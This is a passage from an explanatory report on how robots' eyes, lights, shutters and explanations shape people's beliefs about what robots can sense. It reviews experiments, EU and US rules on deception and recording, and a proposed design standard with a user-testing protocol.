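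The extended blocks were meant to hide the parts of the table Pepper couldn't see. But the headset can only add light to a scene, so the blocks looked translucent and the tools behind them remained visible. Some people noticed the blocks but took them for beams coming out of Pepper's eyes, so they drew the opposite of the right conclusion. One thought Pepper could see the red screwdriver because "the flare illuminated" it. Another thought a screwdriver was out of view because it was not inside the "cone".

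The four people who misjudged the extended blocks rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 on average. Four people are too few to show that this design caused overconfidence, but confidence was high in general. People who misjudged the robot with no indicator, with the sockets or with the blocks beside the eyes averaged between 5.3 and 5.6, about the same as everyone else. A designer therefore can't find out whether users are right about what a robot can see by asking only whether they are sure.

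Wang and colleagues suggest rectangular panels, or a headset that can hide real objects. The blocks on the table did not cause the misreading, but people took almost five seconds longer with them than with the extended blocks. Some also wondered what the blocks on the table had to do with the robot, so Wang and colleagues recommend connecting the markers on the table to the robot's eyes.

Few people will wear a headset to talk to a robot in a shop. Wang and colleagues are also exploring an overhead projector that draws the edges of Pepper's view on the table, and poses in which Pepper holds its hands beside its eyes or stretches out its arms. The projected lines would mark the wrong area unless they moved with Pepper's head. The poses need no extra equipment, but Pepper can't hand objects to people while it is using both arms to show what it can see.

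### Eighty-six ways to show that a sensor is off

A field-of-view indicator shows what a camera covers when the camera is on, but people at home may also want to know whether it is on. Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, asked 22 people in three focus groups to invent ways for a robot to show the state of its camera, microphone and internet connection. They came up with 86 designs, from text on a screen to a robot that destroys itself. In 33 of these, the robot physically prevents the camera, microphone or connection from working, for example by covering the camera, while the other 53 only signal that one of them is off.

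Windl and colleagues then asked 1,720 people online to each read a one-sentence description of one design and rate it on several scales from 0 to 100. About 20 people rated each design. The table gives some of the designs' average ratings for how understandable they were and how far people trusted that the function was really off.

| What the robot does | Understandable | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the microphone's cable | 81 | 69 |
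| Crosses its arms to signal that it is offline | 81 | 63 |
| Puts a cover over its camera | 77 | 63 |
| Faces the wall to signal that the camera is off | 79 | 46 |
| Displays the camera's state on its screen | 81 | 42 |
| Uses a light to signal that the camera is off | 67 | 40 |
| Displays a face that shuts its eyes | 77 | 30 |
| Faces the wall to stop the microphone from recording | 50 | 14 |

Removing the microphone's cable had the highest average of all 86 designs on both scales. With 20 raters, an average for trust could easily be off by 12 points in either direction, so the order near the top may be luck. The camera cover's 33-point lead in trust over the closed eyes is too large to be luck. People found the closed eyes as understandable as the cover but doubted that the camera was off. Their doubt is reasonable, because software can draw closed eyes while the camera runs. A visitor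 who isn't thinking about privacy may be less suspicious than the raters, who had just read that the robot was protecting their privacy.

Trust didn't always depend on whether the robot's action had any effect. Crossing its arms doesn't affect a robot's internet connection, but people trusted this as much as a cover over the camera. They were more discerning about sound, trusting a cover over the microphone much less than one over the camera (42 vs. 63). They had little trust that a robot had stopped recording when it faced the wall or leaned against a pillow, presumably because they knew a microphone would still pick up sound.

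Each description told people what the robot's action meant, so the ratings for understanding show that people found the explanation sensible, not that they would have worked it out. Few people who saw a robot cross its arms would conclude that it was offline. The ratings also can't show whether anyone would notice a signal. The camera light scored 61 for noticeability, but fewer than half of the people in Portnoff and colleagues' experiment noticed a real webcam light. Windl and colleagues recommend testing some of the designs with prototypes.

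The focus groups also discussed drawbacks. A robot that has disconnected its camera, microphone and internet may be unable to receive the command to restart, and a robot that goes to its docking station can't finish cleaning. Some people wanted a lock that only a person could open, because a robot that can shut itself in a box can also open it. Others pointed out that a sound is more useful than a light when the robot is under the sofa.

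### What households ask for

In *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues invited 15 households to design privacy features with a robot in the room. The 36 participants were aged 3 to 67. The robot was a Temi, which has wheels and a touchscreen. A researcher openly controlled it to act out people's suggestions.

About half of the households suggested that the robot turn its camera away or tilt it towards the ceiling. Some proposed that it show a sleeping face or a picture of the moon when it wasn't collecting data. But almost all wanted physical controls, such as an off button, a lens cover or removable storage. Several people said they didn't believe that a smart speaker had stopped listening unless they had unplugged it. In an online experiment, Ahmad, Akter and colleagues (2022, *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants*) similarly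 found that people considered devices with built-in physical controls more trustworthy and usable than devices without them.

These studies measured what people want, which may not be what gives them accurate beliefs. One of Li and colleagues' participants thought she might like the robot's face because it was unsettling and reminded her that the robot was "passively listening all the time". Removing the face to make her comfortable would have removed an accurate cue. Others disliked interruptions, and one said that having to tell a robot repeatedly to "close your ears" would be too much.

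### Shutters, eyelids and turning away

*PrivacEye* (2018) describes a head-worn camera with an opaque shutter that opens when the camera is active and closes when it isn't. The people interviewed liked the idea, and *PrivacEye* recommends it because a cover, unlike an indicator light, can't be faked. That is true for ordinary video, but the shutter material has to block whatever the sensor detects. The dark plastic window on a television remote control looks opaque but lets infrared light through, so a shutter made from it wouldn't stop an infrared camera.

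A shutter also has to cover the right lens. If Pepper had eyelids, they would leave its colour cameras uncovered. Closing them would give people more reason to think that Pepper couldn't see them, but it still could. Moving the cameras into the eyes first would make closed eyelids an accurate cue.

Turning away is weaker evidence than a shutter, because it protects people only if every camera turns and nothing behind the robot reflects the room. *Ask Before It Tells* (2026) combines the two methods in a bedside robot whose head turns to the wall while its lens retracts. In an early version with a paper face, the lens was the pupil of the eye, so the camera was where people would expect it. Showing the robot a palm starts the privacy mode, and a timer ends it. A patient who doesn't know about the timer might fall asleep believing that the camera will stay covered all night. The researchers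 left this mode out of their trials and acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people understand it.

None of these designs stops a microphone. Mhaidli, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Listen Only When Spoken To*, changed a smart speaker to match what people expect. It activates its microphone or its speech recognition only when someone looks at it or speaks at a certain volume, so a person who thinks that a device listens when spoken to is right. But the speaker needs a sensor to detect gaze and has to pick up sound to measure volume, so it is always sensing something.

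Visual signals also exclude people who can't see them. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) reports interviews with people with visual impairments about how hard it is to tell when someone near them is using a camera. A camera shutter would protect them, but they would need to touch it or hear it click to know whether it was closed. Some of the people interviewed for *Is it always watching?* (2025) wanted robots to give a visual or audio cue when collecting data, and robots that gave both would reach more people.

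### Signals that need an explanation

In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) tested a signal and an explanation, separately and together. They showed 122 people videos of someone teaching a robot the names of objects. The robot recognised an object only by a printed marker similar to a QR code, accepted only certain phrases and followed a fixed sequence of steps. None of this was obvious from watching it.

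Some people first watched an instruction video that explained the robot's hardware and software without using human terms such as "hear". Others saw a display beside the robot that showed its camera image, with a box around each detected marker. The display also showed the words the robot had recognised, in green if it could interpret them and in red if it couldn't. A third group got both the video and the display, and a fourth got neither.

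Everyone then had to explain three failures. The person teaching the robot held a cup with the marker turned away, said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup", or named the cup before showing it. Across all three, people who had both the instruction video and the display were significantly better at explaining what had gone wrong than people who had neither (p < .001). Neither the video nor the display alone made a significant difference overall, though the video alone seems to have helped people explain the marker failure (p = .016), which involved a limit the video had explicitly described.

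This makes sense because the display showed what the robot was doing at each moment and the instruction video explained what that meant. Without that explanation, a red speech bubble could mean that the robot misheard, disagreed or was angry. The result may also help explain why written statements did so little for Thellman and Ziemke's participants, who had nothing on the robot to connect them to. Pepper's eye colours have the opposite problem, since visitors see the signal but usually haven't read the manual.

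People who explained all three failures rated the robot less humanlike than people who explained none. Hindemith and colleagues take this as a sign of a better mental model. But people who already thought of robots as machines may have been better at finding the faults.

A signal can also create a new false belief. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (2020), people taught robots that could not learn. The robots' average intelligence rating rose from 2.10 without engagement signals to 5.63 when they showed engagement through both attention and behaviour, and people expected the teaching to work better. A designer who adds a nod to show that a robot is receiving speech should therefore check whether people also conclude that it will remember what they said.

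A robot could explain itself in conversation instead of through a manual. Grasso, Willamowski and Park (2024) found that conversations about privacy with a robot or virtual agent showed promise, but that the technology still limited them and people sometimes preferred to talk to a human. The answers also have to be correct, because a machine that misdescribes its own hearing, as ChatGPT did, can add a second false belief instead of correcting the first.

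### Learning by watching

Thellman and Ziemke's viewers began to revise their assumptions after seeing a robot give one surprising answer. Designers could plan such observations. *Show Me What You Can Do* (2021) used three simulated robots to compare movements as ways of teaching people how far a robot's arm can reach. The same approach could teach people how far a robot can see.

Suppose Pepper stands one metre from the 1.82-metre table with its head still, and correctly reports whether it can see a cup. The right-hand edge of its view must be somewhere in the 91 centimetres between the middle of the table and its right end. A person who always puts the cup halfway along the remaining stretch halves the uncertainty with each question. After four questions, they know where the edge is to within

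91 / 2⁴ ≈ 6 centimetres.

If the view is symmetrical, they also know where the other edge is. This takes perhaps a minute and no equipment. Changing the object or the question would test understanding in a similar way.

People can learn little from watching a robot about what it senses or stores without reacting. They may also overgeneralize from a few successes. A robot that detects a child on the stairs five times in daylight may miss the same child at night.

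### What each remedy corrects and what it costs

None of these experiments compared all four remedies on the same robot, so this comparison relies partly on reasoning about how each remedy works.

| Remedy | What it corrects best | What it leaves uncorrected | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the body | Where a camera is, how wide its view is and whether something blocks it | What the software understands and where data goes | The manufacturer has to plan it early and revise it when the hardware changes |
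| Add a signal | States that change, such as listening or tracking | The beliefs of people who miss the signal or don't know what it means | It can be misread, or fail separately from the sensor |
| Explain in words | Facts with no visible sign, such as who receives a recording | What the robot is doing at this moment | Each person has to read or hear it, and remember it |
| Let people watch | What the robot can do in practice, including what it understands | Silent sensing and rare failures | Time, and mistakes made while learning |

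A manufacturer pays for a shutter or a deep eye socket, and everyone who can see it may benefit, including a visitor who has never heard of the robot. Explanations and demonstrations take up each user's time, and someone who walks past a robot in a shopping centre gets neither. Changing a machine's body is therefore especially useful where strangers meet it. A factory worker who shares a table with a robot every day can more easily learn from a briefing, lines on the table and an hour of practice.

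Even the best of these designs isn't accurate enough to rely on when a mistaken belief could get someone injured. One of the 20 people who saw the blocks on the table still misjudged what Pepper could see, and with so few people the true error rate could be as high as 25%. A robot that could crush a hand therefore has to stop when a hand is in its way, even if the person was sure the robot could see them.

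## What do laws and standards require, and what should a design standard add?

A manufacturer can learn from experiments which shutter or marker gives people accurate beliefs, but only a rule can require the manufacturer to fit one. Two hypothetical robots help test the existing rules. The first has large eyes but no camera. The second closes its eyes in sleep mode while its camera keeps saving video.

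| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Robot with eyes but no camera | Robot that records with its eyes closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 4 of the Principles of Robotics | Voluntary | Covered only if the design exploits vulnerable users | Covered only if the design exploits vulnerable users |
| BS 8611 | Voluntary | Covered, as a hazard to consider | Covered, as a hazard to consider |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Covered only through information and explanations | Covered only through information and explanations |
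| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Binding since August 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Binding since February 2025 | Covered only if significant harm is likely | Covered only if significant harm is likely |
| EU data protection law | Binding since 2018 | Not covered if it collects no personal data | Covered, with an exemption for households |
| US ban on deceptive trade practices | Binding | Covered if it misleads reasonable consumers about something important | Covered if it misleads reasonable consumers about something important |

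### Voluntary principles and standards

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science to discuss robots. The group wrote five principles for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them with commentary. Under Principle 4, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and "their machine nature should be transparent".

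The first part protects only vulnerable users, so it doesn't help an alert adult who thinks that closed eyes mean the camera is off. The second part protects everyone, but only from mistaking a machine for something else, and neither of the invented robots is disguised as anything else. A simpler version for the general public is narrower still, because it mentions the illusion of "emotions and intent" but not the senses.

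In their commentary, Boden and colleagues go further than the rule. They say that anyone who deals with a robot should be able to find out what it really is, perhaps through a visible bar code or a register of what each robot can do. A register could list the second robot's camera, but a guest would look it up only if they were already suspicious.

The group that wrote the EPSRC principles of robotics found Principle 4 the hardest to word. It meant all five principles to inform debate, not to serve as "hard-and-fast laws". Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that nobody had asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. Bryson also argues that there should be a way to update the principles.

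BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporated the principles in 2016, and the British Standards Institution revised the guide in 2023. The 2016 edition lists deception as a hazard whether or not it is intentional, and advises designers to avoid deceiving people through a robot's behaviour or appearance. That covers both invented robots. But the guide sets no limit on how many people may be misled, so a manufacturer can decide that the hazard is small and leave the eyes unchanged.

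IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an international engineering association, is easier to test. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. However, it measures what information and explanations a system provides, not what people believe about the system. A manual that describes Pepper's forehead camera could help the robot reach one of the lower levels for users, even though most visitors will look at its eyes and never open the manual.

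### A duty to say "this is an AI"

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* (2026) give this date and explain that people must learn of the system's "artificial, non-human nature". The guidelines' examples include humanoid robots and robotic pets.

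A prominent notice that reads "You are interacting with an AI system" would probably satisfy this duty for both invented robots, but it would correct neither false belief. A notice that reads "The camera is in the forehead" would correct a belief about sensing but would not satisfy Article 50(1), because it doesn't mention AI.

As a result, the rule does not fully achieve its purpose. The European Commission says disclosure should help people trust AI systems to the right degree and avoid relying on them too much. Someone who knows that a robot is a machine but wrongly thinks it can see will still rely on it too much. The guidelines do reject humanlike representations "that may mislead users" as a way of disclosing AI, but they don't forbid a humanlike face on a robot that also carries a proper notice.

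The duty also leaves out machines that only collect data. The guidelines exclude systems that can't respond to people, such as facial-recognition gates. A passer-by filmed with camera glasses isn't interacting with an AI system either, so Article 50(1) would not help them.

Article 50(1) requires companies to disclose that an apparent person is a machine, but it does not require them to disclose a remote operator. When a staff member takes control of a home robot, the company does not have to tell the person in the room that they are dealing, at least in part, with another human.

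Article 50(3) comes closer to a duty to disclose perception. Organisations that use AI to infer people's emotions or sort people into categories from biometric data, such as faces or voices, must inform the people exposed to the system. In one of the Commission's examples, notices at every entrance to an exhibition room tell visitors that a system captures their faces to estimate their age group.

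Whether the rule applies to an assistant such as Microsoft's Mico would depend on how the assistant detects sadness. The rule could apply if it used tone of voice, but probably wouldn't if it used only the words. The rule doesn't bind individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the owner of a home robot need not warn guests that the robot reads their emotions. A company that runs the robot's service might have to warn them, if the company itself counts as a user of the system.

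The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act delay some requirements, simplify others for small organisations and extend the bans to AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. None of them adds a duty to show what a machine senses.

### Bans on deception

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair people's ability to make informed decisions, materially distort their behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even without intent to manipulate. The law firm Freshfields summarises the Commission's view that deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

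A sleeping face on a robot that is recording could fit that description. If a guest undresses in front of the robot and strangers see the video, the harm could well be significant. A shop customer who wastes a minute waving at a robot that can't see has not suffered significant harm. Someone who collapses and waits for that robot to help may suffer significant harm.

The European Commission wants a narrow reading of the bans because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such penalties suit the worst cases but give engineers little guidance on design decisions such as where to put a camera.

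The US test of deception fits perception cues better. Hartzog (2015) argues in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, should take the lead on consumer robots. Under the FTC's test, a company acts deceptively if its representation, omission or practice is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The misleading point must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect the consumer's choices.

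This test depends on what reasonable people are likely to believe, which researchers can measure. It doesn't depend on intent, on whether users are vulnerable or on whether the machine contains AI. Eyes on a robot without a camera could be a misleading representation, and so could closed eyes on a robot that is recording. Hartzog adds that people are easy to mislead because films and books have given them exaggerated ideas of what robots can do.

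The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for their advertising claims before they make them. If it treated a robot's eyes as a claim that the robot can see, the manufacturer would need evidence that it can. This would extend the principle beyond advertising, but the FTC has already treated a screen design as deceptive. In 2012 it settled a case against DesignerWare, whose software let rental shops secretly photograph customers through the webcams of rented computers. The software also displayed a fake registration window to collect contact details. The FTC called the photography unfair and the fake window deceptive.

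FTC enforcement is limited because the agency usually acts after a product has gone on sale, and against one company at a time. It is also less clear how the test protects a guest who never bought or chose the robot. However, Hartzog notes that the FTC generally defers to industry standards, so a good standard on perception cues could influence its decisions without a new law.

### Rules on recording

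EU data protection law covers the second robot because its video shows identifiable people. Whoever is responsible for the data must process it fairly and openly and tell people about it. European guidance on designing for data protection counts deceptive design as unfair. The law doesn't cover the first robot's eyes, because that robot has no sensors and so collects no data about anyone.

The law has a large gap in the home. *I Spy, with my Little Sensor* (Schafer and Edwards, 2017) describes an exemption that lets people collect data for household purposes, such as photographs of guests for a family album. The exemption remains in current law. A robot could collect far more data than a host with a camera, keep it longer and share it more widely. A company that receives the recordings has its own duties, but a guest may not know which company that is.

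Schafer and Edwards also quote British guidance on body-worn cameras, which comes closer to a rule about cues. It recommends a clear sign, for example on the wearer's uniform, that shows recording is taking place and "whether the recording includes audio". A single white light on a pair of glasses doesn't show whether audio is being recorded.

Newer laws and proposed laws mostly require sellers to inform the buyer. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires sellers of connected products to tell buyers what data the product can generate, whether it does so continuously and where it stores the data. In 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act, which would require manufacturers to disclose a camera or microphone before sale, except in products that people would reasonably expect to contain one. A robot with large eyes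 might qualify for that exception because its eyes suggest a camera, even if its only camera is in the back of its head.

New EU rules will also cover toys and autonomous machines, but with aims other than showing a child or a worker what the machine can sense. The toy regulation, which applies from 2030, requires manufacturers to consider how digital toys affect children's mental health. The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires some autonomous machines to communicate to operators what they are going to do and why.

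European regulators have been more specific about signals on glasses. The European Data Protection Board has called for bright lights, sounds or voice cues, which would at least reach bystanders. Germany's ban on disguised recording devices also protects bystanders. But the German regulator accepted Meta's glasses, which shows that a light can satisfy such a rule even if it doesn't always come on with the camera.

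### What scholars have proposed

Schafer and Edwards propose amending Principle 4 so that robots may not mislead anyone about their "sensory capacities", whether by accident or on purpose. Lilian Edwards helped write the original principles.

Schafer and Edwards start from the simple ways people protect their privacy, such as whispering, closing a door or stepping out of sight. These work only if people know what an observer can sense. Victorian employers knew what their servants could see and hear, but a homeowner can't tell by looking whether a robot also detects heat. Schafer and Edwards therefore advise against giving a robot forward-looking eyes if it senses infrared in all directions, unless the design shows its real abilities in some other way.

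The amendment would protect more than personal data. A factory robot might learn a worker's movements well enough to make their job less secure, and a worker who doesn't know the robot is watching can't object. In 2017 Schafer and Edwards conceded that their claim about how people interpret robot eyes needed more evidence, and Wang and colleagues' experiment with Pepper has since provided some.

Showing people where a robot's sensors are can also make the robot less safe. In an example from the same paper, a self-driving robot slows down when its sensors detect people, and vandals who can see the sensors paint over them. Hiding the sensors would protect them but make it harder for passers-by to avoid being filmed. Schafer and Edwards suggest that people will be less inclined to interfere with a robot that keeps only the data it needs to navigate and then deletes it. That is plausible for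 people worried about privacy, but probably not for those who vandalize for fun. A manufacturer could instead mark the area that the sensors cover without revealing the exact position of every lens.

Kaminski and colleagues combine honest anthropomorphism with four other principles: collecting little data, stating its purpose, limiting its use, and giving people feedback and a say while the robot operates. The first three reduce the harm that false beliefs can cause. If a robot deletes each image within a second, a guest who wrongly thinks the camera is off has less to lose. Kaminski and colleagues also acknowledge that regulating home robots early could have drawbacks.

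In 2025 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed an "emotional alignment design policy". They argue that designers should make AI systems evoke emotional reactions that fit the systems' real capacities and moral status (how much their interests matter for their own sake). A design can go wrong by making people care too much or too little about a machine, much as a perception cue can overstate or understate what the machine senses.

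Their policy addresses a different question, however. A robot vacuum cleaner that whimpers when it gets stuck could violate it even if every sensor is clearly marked. People disagree about whether a machine can suffer, but an engineer can establish whether it has a camera, so a standard for perception cues doesn't have to wait until the moral status of machines is settled.

### A draft standard

The table combines these proposals with the experimental findings. Clauses whose origin is "inferred" follow from the evidence on misleading cues, but no source proposes them in this form.

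| Clause | How to test it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eyes or other visible markers agree with the position and range of the sensors. | Move a target across the edge of each sensor's range and compare the result with the marker. | Schafer and Edwards for the principle, Wang and colleagues' indicators for the test |
| 2. A cue of attention runs only while the machine is detecting what the cue refers to. | Remove the person or cover the sensor. The cue must stop within one second. | Inferred, in line with honest anthropomorphism |
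| 3. A camera or microphone cannot run without its signal, and a separate signal shows saving or sending. | Disconnect the signal and try to start the sensor, then compare the second signal with the data stored and sent. | Inferred from the failures of webcams and glasses |
| 4. A failed sensor switches off its cue and triggers a visible or audible warning. | Unplug each sensor while the machine is running. | Inferred |
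| 5. The machine shows when a person elsewhere can see or hear through it. | Connect from another room. The signal must start before the first picture or sound arrives. | Inferred |
| 6. The manufacturer tests users' beliefs before release and after any change to the sensors or cues. | Compare users' answers and behaviour with the machine's measured abilities. | Pagliarani and colleagues for the comparison; the timing and pass marks are inferred |

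Pepper would fail the first clause because nothing obvious marks its colour cameras. A bright ring around each lens would show where the cameras are, though not how far to the side they can see.

The second clause would allow some scripted glances. A robot that looks at the spot where it is about to hand over a bottle is showing its next action, which it can do accurately without a camera. The clause would apply to a head that seems to follow a person, or a nod while somebody speaks, because these suggest that the robot is detecting something. Random blinking is a borderline case. The manufacturer could keep it if people in the user test didn't take it as a response.

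Wiring can fulfil only half of the third clause, because software does the saving and sending. To check the other half, an inspector would have to examine the machine's storage and network traffic. A smart speaker would need a constant signal for its microphone and a second signal whenever it sends speech to a server. A switch that cuts the microphone's power would let visitors turn off both the microphone and the first signal.

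The fifth clause applies even when the owner has given permission, because guests have not. The signal should also differ from the one for ordinary recording, since a guest may be willing to let software process a picture of the kitchen but not to let an employee watch them eat dinner.

### Testing a home robot

Suppose a company plans to sell a home robot with a camera, microphones and an arm. In sleep mode its face shows closed eyes, but the camera keeps running so the robot can wake when somebody waves. Company staff can also connect to it from an office to help with chores.

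The company recruits 248 people who have never seen the robot and gives them no manual. Each spends five minutes with it in a furnished room and then answers five questions with "yes", "no" or "don't know". For each question, half the people face a situation where the true answer is yes, and half face one where it is no. Otherwise someone who assumed the robot could do everything might get a perfect score.

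| Question | Situation where the answer is yes | Situation where the answer is no | More serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can its camera pick you up now? | The robot is in sleep mode | A shutter covers the lens | "No" when the answer is yes |
| Can it hear you now? | The microphones are on | A switch has cut their power | "No" when the answer is yes |
| Could somebody elsewhere be watching? | A staff member is connected | Nobody can connect | "No" when the answer is yes |
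| Would it notice if you fell here? | You are in the camera's view | You are behind the robot | "Yes" when the answer is no |
| Would the arm stop for your hand? | The hand is within range of a sensor | The hand is in a blind spot | "Yes" when the answer is no |

Pagliarani and colleagues point out that in physical contact with a robot, overestimating its abilities can lead to injury, while underestimating them leaves useful abilities unused. Overestimation is also the more serious error in the last two questions, but in the first three, which concern privacy, underestimation is more serious. Reporting only an average score could hide both problems, so a standard should name the more serious error for each question in advance.

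A reasonable pass mark would require good evidence that fewer than 5% of people make the serious error. With 124 people in each situation, the company could allow two such errors. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be

0.95¹²⁴ + 124 × 0.05 × 0.95¹²³ + 7,626 × 0.05² × 0.95¹²² ≈ 4.95%,

so a robot with a true error rate of 5% or more would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing that question. Milder errors and answers of "don't know" could together reach 17 out of 124, which would show with similar confidence that their true rate is below 20%. The looser limit makes sense because someone who is unsure about a camera can choose to be careful.

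Suppose 50 of the 124 people who see the sleeping face say that the camera can't pick them up, so the robot fails the test. The company could print a warning on the robot's chest, but it would do better to make those 50 people right by closing a shutter over the camera in sleep mode and letting a voice or a touch wake the robot. Changing the robot is often easier than correcting what people believe about it, and it also protects people who don't read warnings.

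The company should also watch what people do. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study in which people obeyed privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it less trustworthy. An experimenter could give each person a made-up bank code and ask them to read it out over the phone without letting the robot see or hear it. A person who correctly answers that the microphones are on but then reads the code aloud beside the robot has not acted on that knowledge.

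### Cost, clutter, usability and habit

The test is expensive because, at 20 minutes a person, it would take about 83 hours, not counting repeats after design changes. Strict pass marks can also fail good robots by chance. If the true rate of serious errors were 1% on each of the five questions, and the results were independent, the robot would pass all five only about half the time. A company could improve its chances by testing more people, but that would cost more.

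No published experiment has shown that any perception cue, even the best of Wang and colleagues' indicators, meets this pass mark. This is a good reason to apply the strictest limit only where an error could injure or expose someone, and to let manufacturers remove the danger instead of explaining it. If a robot arm stops for every hand, "yes" is the correct answer to the last question. A vacuum cleaner with a bump sensor, no camera and no microphone would need hardly any testing.

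Shared signals would also reduce the testing each manufacturer has to do. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend standard signals for what robots can and cannot do, which people would learn once, like traffic signals. Manufacturers could then reuse much of the evidence that people understand the signals, but each would still have to check that its own robot's face didn't contradict them.

The draft doesn't require a light for every sensor, failure and remote viewer. A robot with that many lights would look like a control panel, and few visitors would work out what they meant. A camera in the robot's eye needs no marker to show where it is, and people can see when a shutter is closed. Designers could save lights and sounds for what the robot's body can't show, such as whether someone is watching remotely.

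Such a standard would make robots somewhat less usable. If a robot's gaze stops whenever its face detector fails, conversations in dim rooms will feel awkward, and people will find the robot less charming. They will also learn that it has lost track of them, which they need to know before they nod or hold up a ticket. A robot with a working microphone could keep a separate listening signal, so people would still know they could speak. The shutter in sleep mode has a more definite drawback, because the robot would no longer wake when somebody waves. A company could offer waking by waving as an option, provided the face didn't look asleep while the camera was on.

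People also stop noticing signals that they see all the time. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and considers a single prominent notice enough for most AI systems, with reminders in riskier situations. A single notice works for a fact that never changes, such as that the system is a machine. But a camera can turn on or off from minute to minute, so one notice can't show whether it is on, and people will soon stop noticing a light that is nearly always on.

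Once people are used to a robot, a shutter or a switch is more useful than a light or a sound, because they can check it when they have something to hide, even if they have ignored it for weeks. A five-minute test with newcomers can't show how quickly people stop noticing lights and sounds. To test that, the company would have to bring some of the same people back after they have had the robot at home for a month and ask the questions again.
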